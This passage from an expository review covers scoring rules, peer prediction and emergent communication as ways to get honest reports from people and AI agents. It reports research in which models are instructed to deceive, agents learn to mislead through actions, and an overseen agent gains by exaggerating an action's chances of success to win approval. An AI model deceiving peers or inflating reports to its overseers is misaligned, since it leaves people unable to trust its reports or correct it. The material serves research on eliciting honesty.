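The sellers' stated plans were less reassuring. When the researchers asked about these plans before the sellers acted, all the sellers planned to exploit the final round, 63% showed an intention to shed a bad record by returning under a new identity, and 23% to build a reputation on cheap goods and then cheat on expensive ones. Asking about a tactic can suggest it, so these figures may overstate how many sellers would have thought of each tactic unprompted.

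These agents ran on models well behind the strongest of late 2026, and agents built on newer models may respond more to their records. Besides patience, the threshold for honesty assumes that the listener stops buying when she discovers a lie and that the speaker understands this is why his sales fell.

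## Payments that reward reporting one's belief

Reputation restrains an adviser only if he wants the listener's future business. If they deal only once, the listener can instead ask him for the probability that the product is Good and pay him more the closer his answer is to the actual outcome. Unlike a fine for lying, this doesn't require proof that he lied.

She has to choose the formula with care, because some formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose he states a probability r that the product is Good, and she pays him r if it is Good and 1 − r if it is Bad. If he believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns him 0.58 on average, but reporting 1 earns him 0.70. Under this formula, he earns the most on average by claiming certainty whenever his belief is above one half.

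### Scores for outcomes that someone observes

The *quadratic score*, also called the Brier score after Glenn Brier's 1950 paper on weather forecasts, avoids this. Let x be 1 if the product is Good and 0 if it is Bad. The speaker receives 1 − (x − r)². If he believes that the probability of Good is p, he expects to fall short of the maximum payment by

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r²

= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

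His report doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is smallest when r = p, so he does best to report his belief. If he believes 0.7 but reports 0.9, his expected score falls by 0.2², from 0.79 to 0.75. More generally, *Elicitation for Aggregation* (2014) defines a scoring rule as *strictly proper* if only reporting one's true prediction maximises the expected score.

A single payment is weak evidence of sincerity. When the product turns out Good, the speaker who said 0.9 gets 0.99, but he would have got only 0.91 for reporting his actual belief of 0.7. He expects exaggerating to pay more seven times in ten, but it lowers his average payment because his losses in the other three cases outweigh those gains.

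The score also rewards accuracy. A sincere speaker who knows only that half of all products are Good expects a score of 0.75. If he first inspects the product with a test that is right nine times in ten, he reports 0.9 or 0.1 and expects 0.91. He therefore gains by inspecting whenever it costs him less than 0.16.

The *logarithmic score* is another strictly proper rule. It pays log r if the product is Good and log(1 − r) if it is Bad. Both amounts are negative or zero, so in practice the listener would add a fixed sum. The two rules agree on the best report but punish departures from it differently. The table gives the expected cost of each report to a speaker who believes 0.7, using natural logarithms:

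| Reported probability | Cost under the quadratic score | Cost under the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.09 | Unlimited |

The quadratic score penalizes understating and overstating a belief by 0.2 equally, and even a false claim of certainty costs only 0.09. Under the logarithmic score, a speaker who claims certainty and is wrong owes an infinite amount. Nobody can collect that, so a listener using this rule has to limit how close reports may come to 0 or 1.

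### When the speaker has a stake in the answer

These results assume that the speaker cares only about his score. Suppose he also gains s for each unit of probability he states, perhaps because his employer likes optimistic forecasts, and that the listener multiplies the quadratic score by M. He then chooses r to maximise sr − M(r − p)², which gives

r = p + s/(2M).

With s = 0.1, he overstates his belief by 0.05 when M = 1 and by 0.01 when M = 5. A larger payment reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. The score works like the penalty for lying in the flood-defence example, where the engineer exaggerated by b/k.

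As with the engineer, a listener who knows s and M can subtract the exaggeration, except at the top of the scale. With M = 1, every speaker whose belief is 0.95 or more says 1. The logarithmic score avoids this bunching because only a completely certain speaker would say 1.

The commission in the advice game is a harder case because the adviser gets all of it or none. Suppose he cares only about his commission c and his score, and is now unsure of the product's quality. The listener wants to buy when his belief is at least two thirds. If she buys whenever he reports two thirds or more, he will report two thirds when his belief is lower, as long as this reduces his expected score by less than c. With c = 1.5 and M = 37.5, he does so for any belief between 0.47 and two thirds. At a belief of 0.47, buying loses her 0.6 on average.

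Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, show that she can solve this by raising her standard. She should set it at the report that costs exactly c to make for a speaker whose belief is two thirds. They call this the *reserve*. Under the quadratic score it is

⅔ + √(c/M),

or 0.87 in this example. An adviser who believes 0.60 would have to exaggerate by 0.27 to reach it, which would cost him more than his commission. One who believes 0.70 finds the exaggeration worthwhile. She therefore buys in exactly the cases where she would have bought if she could read his mind, even though every adviser with a belief between 0.67 and 0.87 overstates it.

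This requires a large payment, with M at least nine times the commission, because the reserve cannot exceed 1. She can subtract a fixed sum from every payment to keep the average cost down, but the adviser must then be able to pay her when his forecast is badly wrong. She also has to know his commission. If it were 3.375 instead of 1.5, he would meet her standard of 0.87 with any belief above 0.57.

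In Lovén and Tarkoma's model of AI oversight, an agent reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed, receives a score for accuracy, and gets permission to act if the reported probability is high enough. If the overseer instead approved actions at random, with a probability that rose linearly with the report, this would distort reports in a simpler way, but the overseer would approve some bad actions and refuse some good ones. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that whenever perfect screening is possible, the overseer's best approval rule is not linear, so an overseer who wants good decisions creates an incentive to exaggerate.

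Another approach cancels the speaker's stake in the listener's decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before choosing between the town park and a private banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the mayor rents it. Boutilier's *compensation rule* pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever he gains from her decision. His total equals the score, so he reports his belief.

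The buyer has to know the size of the adviser's commission to deduct it. Boutilier shows that a small error in her estimate does limited harm, because a misreport can change her decision only when the adviser's belief is close to the point where she is indifferent. In the advice game with M = 10, if she underestimates the commission by 0.1, he will exaggerate by at most √(0.1/10), or 0.1. She may then buy when the probability of Good is as low as 0.57, in which case she loses 0.3 on average.

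The speaker must also be willing to take part. An adviser loses nothing by accepting the deduction if his listener won't buy without advice. If she would buy anyway, accepting it costs him his commission, and she has to compensate him. Boutilier concludes that she should look for an adviser whose interests are close to hers, or whose stake is small compared with her own.

### When the report changes what happens

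A speaker with no stake in the listener's decision may still mislead her if his report determines which outcome she sees. Suppose she can fund project A or project B, and he believes that A has a 60% chance of success and B a 10% chance. She will fund the one he rates higher and pay him a quadratic score for his forecast of that project. If he is honest, she funds A and his expected score is 0.76. If he says that A has no chance, she funds B and his false forecast for A is never tested. His expected score is then 0.91, because B's failure is easier to predict.

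*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes how ordinary proper scores fail when the listener can take only one decision, because only the forecast for that decision can be checked against what happens. *Decision scoring rules* fix this by having the listener choose partly at random, with some chance of selecting each action. She then divides the speaker's score by the probability of the action she took. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) sets out this method.

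Suppose she funds the project he favours 95% of the time and the other project 5% of the time. A forecast that she tests only one time in 20 counts 20 times as much when she does test it, so both forecasts carry the same weight in his expected payment. If he reports honestly, his expected total is 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67. If he says A has no chance, his expected score for A falls to 0.40 and his total to 1.31. However, she has to fund the worse project one time in 20, which lowers her chance of success from 60% to 57.5%. That loss may be acceptable for small grants but is hardly acceptable for surgery.

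With two speakers she may not need to randomise. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes that the speakers compete for a fixed total payment, so one speaker's gain is the other's loss, and that the listener judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives it. Suppose both speakers hold the beliefs above and both say that A has no chance. Neither gains by steering her to B, because the easier forecast improves both scores equally. If one instead says that A has a 60% chance, she funds A, and he outscores his rival by 0.36 on average. The paper proves that in every equilibrium she takes the action she would choose if she knew what the speakers know.

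A forecast can also change the probability of the event itself. Most work on scoring rules assumes that it does not, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes McCarthy stating this assumption in 1956. Suppose an analyst publishes a probability r that a bank will fail, and worried depositors make the true probability 0.3 + 0.5r. A forecast of 0.6 is self-consistent, because publishing it makes the true probability 0.6, and it earns him 0.76 on average under the quadratic score. If he instead publishes a probability of 1, the true probability rises to 0.8 and he earns 0.80 on average. He earns more by publishing a number he does not believe, because doing so makes the event more predictable.

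Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds that strictly proper scores fail to deter this kind of manipulation and constructs a simple class of rules that does. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that when an event has two outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, a suitable score can bring the best report as close as desired to a self-consistent one. No score can guarantee this when there are more than two outcomes.

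### When nobody observes the truth

Often there is no outcome to score a report against, as when a speaker reports whether a restaurant is pleasant or a referee's opinion is fair. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed *peer prediction* in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. This method pays each speaker according to how well his report predicts another speaker's.

Suppose two customers try a product whose quality is equally likely to be high or low. Each gets an impression that is right 80% of the time, independently of the other's. If one customer's impression is "high", the chance that the other's is also "high" is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The listener treats a report of "high" as a forecast that the other customer will say "high" with probability 0.68, and a report of "low" as a forecast of 0.32. She then applies the quadratic score to that forecast.

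If the other customer is truthful, a customer with a "high" impression expects a payment of 1 − 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.782 for reporting it. If he falsely reports "low", his forecast becomes 0.32 although he believes 0.68, which lowers his expected payment by 0.36², to 0.653. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium, although nobody ever learns the quality.

In this example the rule simply rewards agreement, paying 0.898 for a match and 0.538 for a mismatch. Scoring the implied forecast matters more when one answer is much more common. Suppose 90% of products are high quality. A customer with a "low" impression still thinks there is a 0.62 probability that the other customer will say "high", so a plain reward for agreement would lead him to say "high" too. Peer prediction treats a report of "low" as a forecast of 0.62 and a report of "high" as a forecast of 0.78, so he reports "low", which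 matches his belief.

However, truthful reporting is only one of the equilibria. If both customers always say "high", each earns 0.898, more than the 0.782 they earn by being honest, and neither needs to try the product. The listener then pays more and learns nothing about its quality. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) names this as a weakness of the original method, along with its need for a designer who knows all the relevant probabilities in advance.

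### Removing the reward for empty agreement

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a fix that applies when speakers report on several similar tasks, such as judging products. The listener pays 1 when two speakers agree about the same product, and subtracts 1 when one speaker's report on a product matches the other's report on a different product. The subtraction removes the reward for agreement that would occur without any information about the particular product.

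| What the two customers do | Agreement on the same product | Agreement across products | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say "high" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both answer at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One tells the truth, the other reverses it | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Both reverse the truth | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Uniform answers now earn nothing. A customer also has a reason to try the product if doing so costs him less than 0.18. The last row is the swapped code from the advice game, which the listener cannot rule out by comparing reports.

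When there are more than two possible answers, the designer has to decide which answers count as agreeing. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) introduced the *correlated agreement* mechanism, which treats two answers as agreeing if they occur together on the same task more often than they would by chance. If one diner's "good" tends to go with another's "excellent", that pair earns the payment too. No combination of strategies then pays more than truthful reporting, and any strategy that ignores the task pays strictly less.

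For this, the designer only needs to know which pairs of answers tend to occur together, not their exact probabilities. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) notes that two speakers and two tasks are enough. For truthful reporting to be strictly best, it also requires that no two answers have the same pattern of agreement with the others. If "good" and "excellent" have the same pattern, a diner can use them interchangeably without losing anything.

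A deeper problem is that speakers may have information in common that the listener doesn't want. Suppose half of the products come in red boxes, regardless of quality, and both customers say "high" for those and "low" for the rest. Their reports always agree on the same product but match only half of the time on different products, so each customer earns 0.50, far more than the 0.18 for honest reviews. The proofs exclude this case by assuming that each speaker has only one thing to report about each task. Two language models trained on much the same text may share many errors and habits of this kind.

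### Answers that are more common than predicted

The multi-task repair needs many similar questions. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, devised a method for a single question put to many people. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a high score if it proves more common than respondents collectively predicted:

score for an answer = log(actual share / average predicted share),

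where the average is geometric. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

This can make it profitable to answer truthfully, even for someone who expects to be in the minority. Suppose 90% of products are high quality, impressions are right 80% of the time, and everybody in a large group tries the same product and answers honestly. Respondents with a "high" impression predict that 22% will say "low", and those with a "low" impression predict 38%.

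| True quality | Share who say "low" | Average predicted share | Score for "low" | Score for "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 24% | −0.19 | 0.07 |
| Low | 80% | 34% | 0.85 | −1.17 |

A respondent with a "low" impression still thinks the product is high quality with probability 0.69, but he expects a score of 0.13 for saying "low" and −0.31 for saying "high". His own impression makes him think "low" is more common than others predict, and the score rewards that difference. If everybody said "high" and expected everybody else to, the actual and predicted shares would be equal and the score would be zero.

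In Prelec's method, the respondents need to know the probabilities but the listener doesn't. His proof assumes that respondents start from the same prior and update it by Bayes' rule, so that they make the same prediction about others if and only if they share an opinion. It also assumes a group so large that one person's answer hardly changes the share of people giving each answer. These assumptions fail if, for example, an enthusiast knows from long experience that hardly anyone shares his taste. His opinion then no longer raises his estimate of how common it is, and the score may favour an untruthful answer.

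### Training language models to state their confidence

Language models answer many questions whose answers somebody can check, so a developer can score their stated confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Theirs adds a quadratic score for the model's stated confidence q:

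reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0.

Under this reward, a model does best to give the answer to which it assigns the highest probability of being right. If that probability is p and the model states a confidence of q = p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p. Giving a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of zero would be a perfect forecast, but the reward would be zero.

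Without a limit on its penalties, the logarithmic score could favor deliberately wrong answers here. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded proper score avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They measured *calibration error* by grouping answers by stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct. One baseline used the ordinary reward, and another added a second model trained to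 estimate whether the first was right.

| Method | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and quadratic score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

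The new reward made the stated confidence far more reliable with almost no loss of accuracy. On mathematics problems it reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, which only matched the second-model baseline. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to reflect on its uncertainty helped much less, lowering its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar tests the new reward still left a large error of 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

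Low calibration error alone would be weak evidence, since a model that answers about 62% of HotpotQA questions correctly could assign 62% confidence to every answer and have almost no calibration error. A better check is whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the trained model gave the correct one higher confidence 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

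These measures all compare the stated confidence with the facts, so they test accuracy. The theory implies that a model which maximises this reward would report its belief, but the experiment did not separately measure what the model believed. The stated confidence also affected nothing except this reward. If a developer also rewarded a model for pleasing users, and users preferred confident answers, the model would have a stake like s and a reason to exaggerate.

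### Language models that pay one another

Several groups have turned to peer prediction for answers that developers cannot check. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had one model propose answers and three others judge them correct or incorrect. Each of the four had about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

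The payment comes from *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019). For each pair of judges, one counts how often they gave each combination of labels and calculates the determinant of the resulting table:

(both "correct" × both "incorrect") − (product of the two kinds of disagreement).

With shares instead of counts, the determinant for two honest judges whose impressions are right 80% of the time would be 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09. If either judge always gives the same label, the determinant is zero. The rule computes the determinant separately for two batches of tasks and multiplies the results, so that the expected payment is never negative. A judge who reverses every label also earns as much as an honest one, because the minus signs of the two determinants cancel. Chen and colleagues keep the judges close to their starting behaviour,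 which makes such a reversal unlikely.

Over ten rounds, the method shifts the probabilities that each judge attaches to its labels towards whatever was rewarded more, without changing the models' parameters. It then takes a majority vote. The baselines ranked answers in other ways, including one that rewards a generator and a single judge for agreeing, and also ended with a majority vote.

| Test | Best single judge at the start | Best baseline vote | Vote after peer payments |
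|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The improvement over the baselines is partly due to two weak judges that lowered the accuracy of the baseline votes. Compared with the best single judge, the gain on ARC-Challenge is about 4 points instead of 9. The GPQA score remains below the 25% expected from guessing on its four-option questions.

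These gains in accuracy probably did not come from greater sincerity. One judge's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 57% to 86%. If its original labels were its honest opinions, a reward that only elicited honest opinions would not have changed them. The judges seem instead to have shifted their labels towards those of their peers, which raised accuracy because the peers were mostly right.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, came closer to testing sincerity, because they told some models to deceive. Their method uses another model, the *expert*, to predict one speaker's answer with and without seeing another speaker's answer. The second speaker earns

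log(probability with his answer) − log(probability without it).

An answer that doesn't help the expert earns nothing, so empty agreement is no longer profitable. The expert only has to know what can be inferred from one answer about another, not which answer is correct.

Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than having a judge model rate the answers directly, even when the judge had seven billion parameters.

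They measured how often an honest copy of a model scored higher than a copy instructed to deceive. Their main finding is that small experts did well against much larger speakers, including some more than 100 times their size, while models that judged answers directly did worse than guessing against deceivers 5–20 times their size. They suggest that a capable expert depends less on what speakers say because it can work out most answers itself, so honest and deceptive answers earn more similar scores.

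The detailed results are less regular than that explanation implies:

| Expert (billions of parameters) | Speakers (billions of parameters) | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM (0.36) | Qwen2.5 (3) | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | Qwen2.5 (7) | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | Qwen2.5 (7) | 44% |
| Mistral (7) | Mistral (7) | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 81% |

An expert larger than the speakers did as well as the smallest expert, and a smaller expert did worse than chance. The choice of expert matters, so a developer would need some questions with known answers to pick a good one, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

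Scores also tracked correctness less well with large experts. Across individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of seven billion. With the larger expert, direct judging had a correlation of 0.24. The correlation between average score and average accuracy across topics also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

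The proof that honesty is an equilibrium covers only the case where one speaker deceives. With four speakers and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model as the expert, the payments favoured honesty when one speaker was deceptive and deception when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, the payments favoured honesty more reliably, but the results were mixed when three of the four speakers were deceptive. The deceptive speakers were copies of one model with the same instructions, so their false answers predicted one another even though they had not agreed on a common story.

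## Agents that learn to communicate by trial and error

A language model trained to state its confidence already has the words for it. Researchers have also trained agents whose symbols start with no meaning, to test whether useful signals can arise from rewards alone. The agents try out symbols and responses, and repeat those that were rewarded before.

One of the simplest methods is *Q-learning*. The speaker keeps a table with an entry Q(s, m) for every state s and message m, which estimates what that message earns in that state. After each round it updates the entry it has just used:

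new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × payoff,

where α sets the speed of learning. With α = 0.05, a payoff of 1 raises an entry of 0.5 to 0.525. The speaker mostly sends the message with the highest entry, but sometimes *explores* by sending another at random, because otherwise it would never discover what the others earn. The listener can learn its responses in the same way. In larger games, neural networks take the place of the tables.

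*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a minimal example, Lewis's lantern game with only two equally likely states, A and B. Each agent earns 0.5 on average by guessing and 1 by using a shared code.

Until a symbol has a settled meaning, nobody can call a message sincere or insincere. Most of these experiments therefore measure informativeness.

### Measuring a learned signal

The usual measure is *mutual information*, which is zero when messages and states are unrelated and grows as one becomes a better guide to the other:

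I = Σ p(s, m) log [ p(s, m) / (p(s) p(m)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and message. With logarithms to base 2, honest advice in the advice game carries 1 bit. An adviser who also calls one in four Bad products "good" conveys 0.55 bits. The swapped code, in which every message is false, carries the full 1 bit.

A message can carry information that the listener doesn't use. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish *positive signalling*, where messages are related to what the speaker sees or does, from *positive listening*, where messages change what the listener does. In their experiment, two agents exchanged messages that had no direct effect on payoffs, and then each chose an action. The payoffs changed every round, and both agents could see them in full.

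The messages seemed to announce the speaker's next action. To check this, the researchers trained other agents whose messages never arrived, because a random symbol replaced each one on the way. A useful message could then earn nothing, but the mutual information between message and action hardly changed:

| Training | 2 actions each | 4 actions each | 8 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
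| Random symbols replace all messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The last row points to the cause. In the other versions, a single network produced both the action and the message. Choosing good actions required the network to group the games by the action that suited them, and its messages reflected that grouping as a side effect.

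A better test is to change only the message and see whether the listener acts differently. Lowe and colleagues call this measure the *causal influence of communication*. They found that the message had practically no effect in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. The listener lost little by ignoring it, because the payoffs alone predicted the speaker's action about as well as the message did.

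Simple correlations between messages and replies can also fail to show that a listener is using the messages. Suppose a speaker always announces its action truthfully and the listener always gives the best reply. If the payoffs change every round, the best reply to the same announcement changes too. Averaged over many rounds, messages and replies look unrelated, although the listener relies on every message.

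### Early experiments with selfish agents

The first results on conflicting interests came from small neural networks between 2018 and 2021. They are now dated, but they set the questions for later work. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew how much it valued each item, but not how much the other agent did. They alternated for 4 to 10 turns, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest offer. If they reached no agreement, both got nothing.

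The researchers varied what the agents could see of each other. On one channel, an agent saw the other's actual offer, which was binding. The other channel carried strings of arbitrary symbols that committed nobody to anything. With the offers hidden, the listener had only these symbols to go on. Some pairs were selfish, and others were prosocial, meaning that each agent's reward was the sum of both agents' gains. The table shows how much of the greatest possible joint gain they achieved, averaged over 20 training runs:

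| Agents | No communication | Free symbols | Free symbols and visible offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% | 92% |

The free channel did not help selfish agents, whose messages mostly repeated a single symbol. Prosocial agents used it to share what they knew. A separate program could identify the second agent's valuations from prosocial agents' messages 81% of the time, compared with 25% for selfish agents and 20% by chance. The messages revealed little about the first agent's valuations, so the second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener.

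Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. However, the experiment compared only the two extremes, and Crawford and Sobel's theory allows rough communication when interests partly align. The agents also had no memory of earlier games, so lying could not damage their reputations.

In a further experiment, a selfish agent played against a group of ten, only one of which was prosocial. When it could see offers but not who was making them, it got 81% of its maximum from the prosocial partner. Name tags, which let it recognise its partners and learn which of them to exploit, raised this to 96%.

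*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, describes a similar failure of free messages among selfish agents in games with many steps. In *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), Noukhovitch and colleagues varied how much the interests of a speaker and a listener conflicted. Agents trained with standard learning methods learned to communicate even when they were partly in competition, and they communicated more when their interests overlapped more. This result is closer to the theory than the claim that selfish agents cannot communicate at all.

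### Why learning can miss an honest equilibrium

Even when honesty is an equilibrium, learning agents may never reach it. In the advice game with a commission of 0.6, both sides would gain from honest advice. But the adviser's messages are random at the start, so the listener loses ½ on average when it buys, whatever it hears, and it learns to stop buying. The adviser then earns nothing whatever it says, so it has no reason to prefer one message to another.

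If only one agent explores, the two remain stuck, because neither has a reason to change until the other does. If the listener buys one product in 20 at random, the adviser's words still have no effect on sales, so the adviser can't learn which words lead to a sale. The listener gains from buying after "good" only when the adviser uses that word more than twice as often for Good products as for Bad ones.

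A listener learns to use messages more easily when it has less to lose by following them. In the game with states A and B, following the messages is no worse than ignoring them, even at the start. The listener therefore gains by following any accidental pattern in the speaker's messages, which gives the speaker a reason to continue the pattern.

In *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication* (2021), the speaker simulates what the listener will infer from each message before choosing one. The method assumes that both agents receive the same reward, so the speaker has no reason to mislead the listener. A speaker with different rewards from the listener's could use the same simulation to choose the most effective lie.

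*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) looks for built-in tendencies that help agents communicate when each learns only from its own experience. One such tendency is to seek influence over others. Lowe and colleagues report that, in another research team's experiments, agents did better in several settings when they received extra reward for changing what others did. But agents can also gain influence dishonestly. For example, an adviser with a commission of 1.5 has great influence when it talks a trusting listener into buying a Bad product.

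The remedies in the negotiation game changed its rewards or rules. Prosocial rewards require a designer who controls what both agents want, which is realistic for a team of robots with one owner but hardly for agents representing a buyer and a seller. Binding offers require someone to enforce them.

### Learning to mislead

Competition can also teach agents to use signals against one another. Dario Floreano, Sara Mitri and colleagues ran food-gathering experiments in which robots' behaviour evolved over generations of selection. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) report in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* that competing teams spontaneously evolved deceptive signals that harmed their opponents and so reduced competition for food. Robots in this line of research also evolved to suppress information near food. A robot that stops signalling there sends no false message,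 and an observer who measured only its signals would find them less informative.

Aitchison and colleagues trained agents directly to deceive, in a game without messages. Four blue soldiers must drag a general to the edge of the map, a red soldier must find and kill him, and a green one cuts wood. Players don't know each other's teams, so every move and shot gives a clue about which team a player is on.

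In one version, the red player earned a bonus for actions that misled the others about its team. The bonus was −log ρ, where

ρ = (probability of the action for a red player) / (average probability of the action over all teams).

The average weights each team by the probability the others assign to the player being on it. By Bayes' rule, the others should multiply their belief that the player is red by ρ. Suppose they think a player is red with probability 0.2, and that in its position a red player would shoot 60% of the time and anyone else 10%. Shooting then gives a ρ of 3, raises their belief to 0.6 and brings a penalty of 1.1. An action that red players take 10% of the time and others 40% lowers the belief to 0.06 and earns a bonus of 1.2.

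The player has to estimate all this, including what the others can see, from its own view of the map. If it believes the others don't know that the general is nearby, it can shoot at him without giving itself away.

Red players trained with the bonus deceived the others and also did better in the game. This shows that agents can learn to shift others' beliefs through ordinary actions, which a rule against false statements would not cover. It does not show that deception would have appeared without the bonus, since the researchers rewarded it.

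### Learning algorithms in the flood-defence game

Crawford and Sobel's game allows a closer comparison with theory. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had two Q-learners play a version with six equally likely states: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Full honesty is an equilibrium here if the bias is at most 0.1. Claiming the next state up would raise the listener's action by 0.2, which overshoots what a speaker with a smaller bias wants by more than the bias itself. The same kind of calculation gives the most informative equilibrium at higher biases:

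| Bias | States the listener can tell apart | Reduction in the listener's loss compared with babbling |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | All six | 100% |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0; 0.2–0.4; 0.6–1 | 86% |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0–0.2; 0.4–1 | 69% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0; 0.2–1 | 43% |
| Above 0.3 | None | 0% |

The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each level of bias. The agents nearly always learned to group neighbouring states together, and with biases between 0.1 and 0.3 they settled on either the best or the second-best equilibrium. Cai and Wang's students had revealed more information than any equilibrium allows, but these agents did not.

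At low biases, the agents fell short of the best outcome. They used six separate messages only when the bias was almost zero. At about 0.05 they were already using only the three groups in the table's second row, although full honesty was still an equilibrium. Longer exploration brought them closer to the best outcome. Their behaviour took between 200,000 and 3.2 million rounds to settle.

The general pattern held across different payoffs and different numbers of states, messages and actions, with one odd exception. When low states were more common than high ones, the listener sometimes earned less than it would have by ignoring the speaker. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this.

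More recently, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) have questioned whether learners settle into stable behaviour at all. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, they pair a Q-learning speaker with a listener who always knows the speaker's current strategy and chooses the best response to it. Their motivating example is a platform such as Airbnb, whose algorithm suggests prices to hosts.

When the speaker and listener have the same interests, babbling does not last. In 1,000 runs with 21 states that started from babbling, the agents always ended with at least 98% of the possible gain from communication. If the speaker happens to send a message slightly more often in one state, the listener's action after that message moves slightly towards that state, so the speaker earns more by sending the message in that state. In the advice game, such a small regularity would not have produced a sale.

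They never reached 100%, even when the speaker started out fully honest, because exploration gives it a reason to exaggerate. If a fifth of its messages are random, a listener who hears "0.10" should choose 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.18, and one who hears "0" should choose 0.10. A speaker whose state is 0.10 therefore does better by saying "0", although both agents want the same thing. By the time exploration fades, the speaker may have grouped the extreme states under one message and have no reason to separate them again.

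Calvano and colleagues prove that a biased speaker never settles into any of the equilibria Crawford and Sobel described. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the speaker used the same message for all the high states. It revealed almost everything about the lower states, but the meanings of its messages kept changing. They change because the speaker in a low state starts using the messages for the states above. The message it abandons is soon sent only by accident, so the listener treats it as uninformative and chooses an action near 0.5. That action suits the speaker in middle states, so it adopts the abandoned message, and the cycle continues.

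Both sides earned more on average than in the best equilibrium. This result depends heavily on the listener being able to follow every change in the code, which a host reading price suggestions might not manage. Calvano and colleagues also tried versions in which some listeners took messages literally or the speaker received a slightly lower payoff for departing from the ordinary meaning. The same patterns appeared, but the speaker used the ordinary vocabulary.

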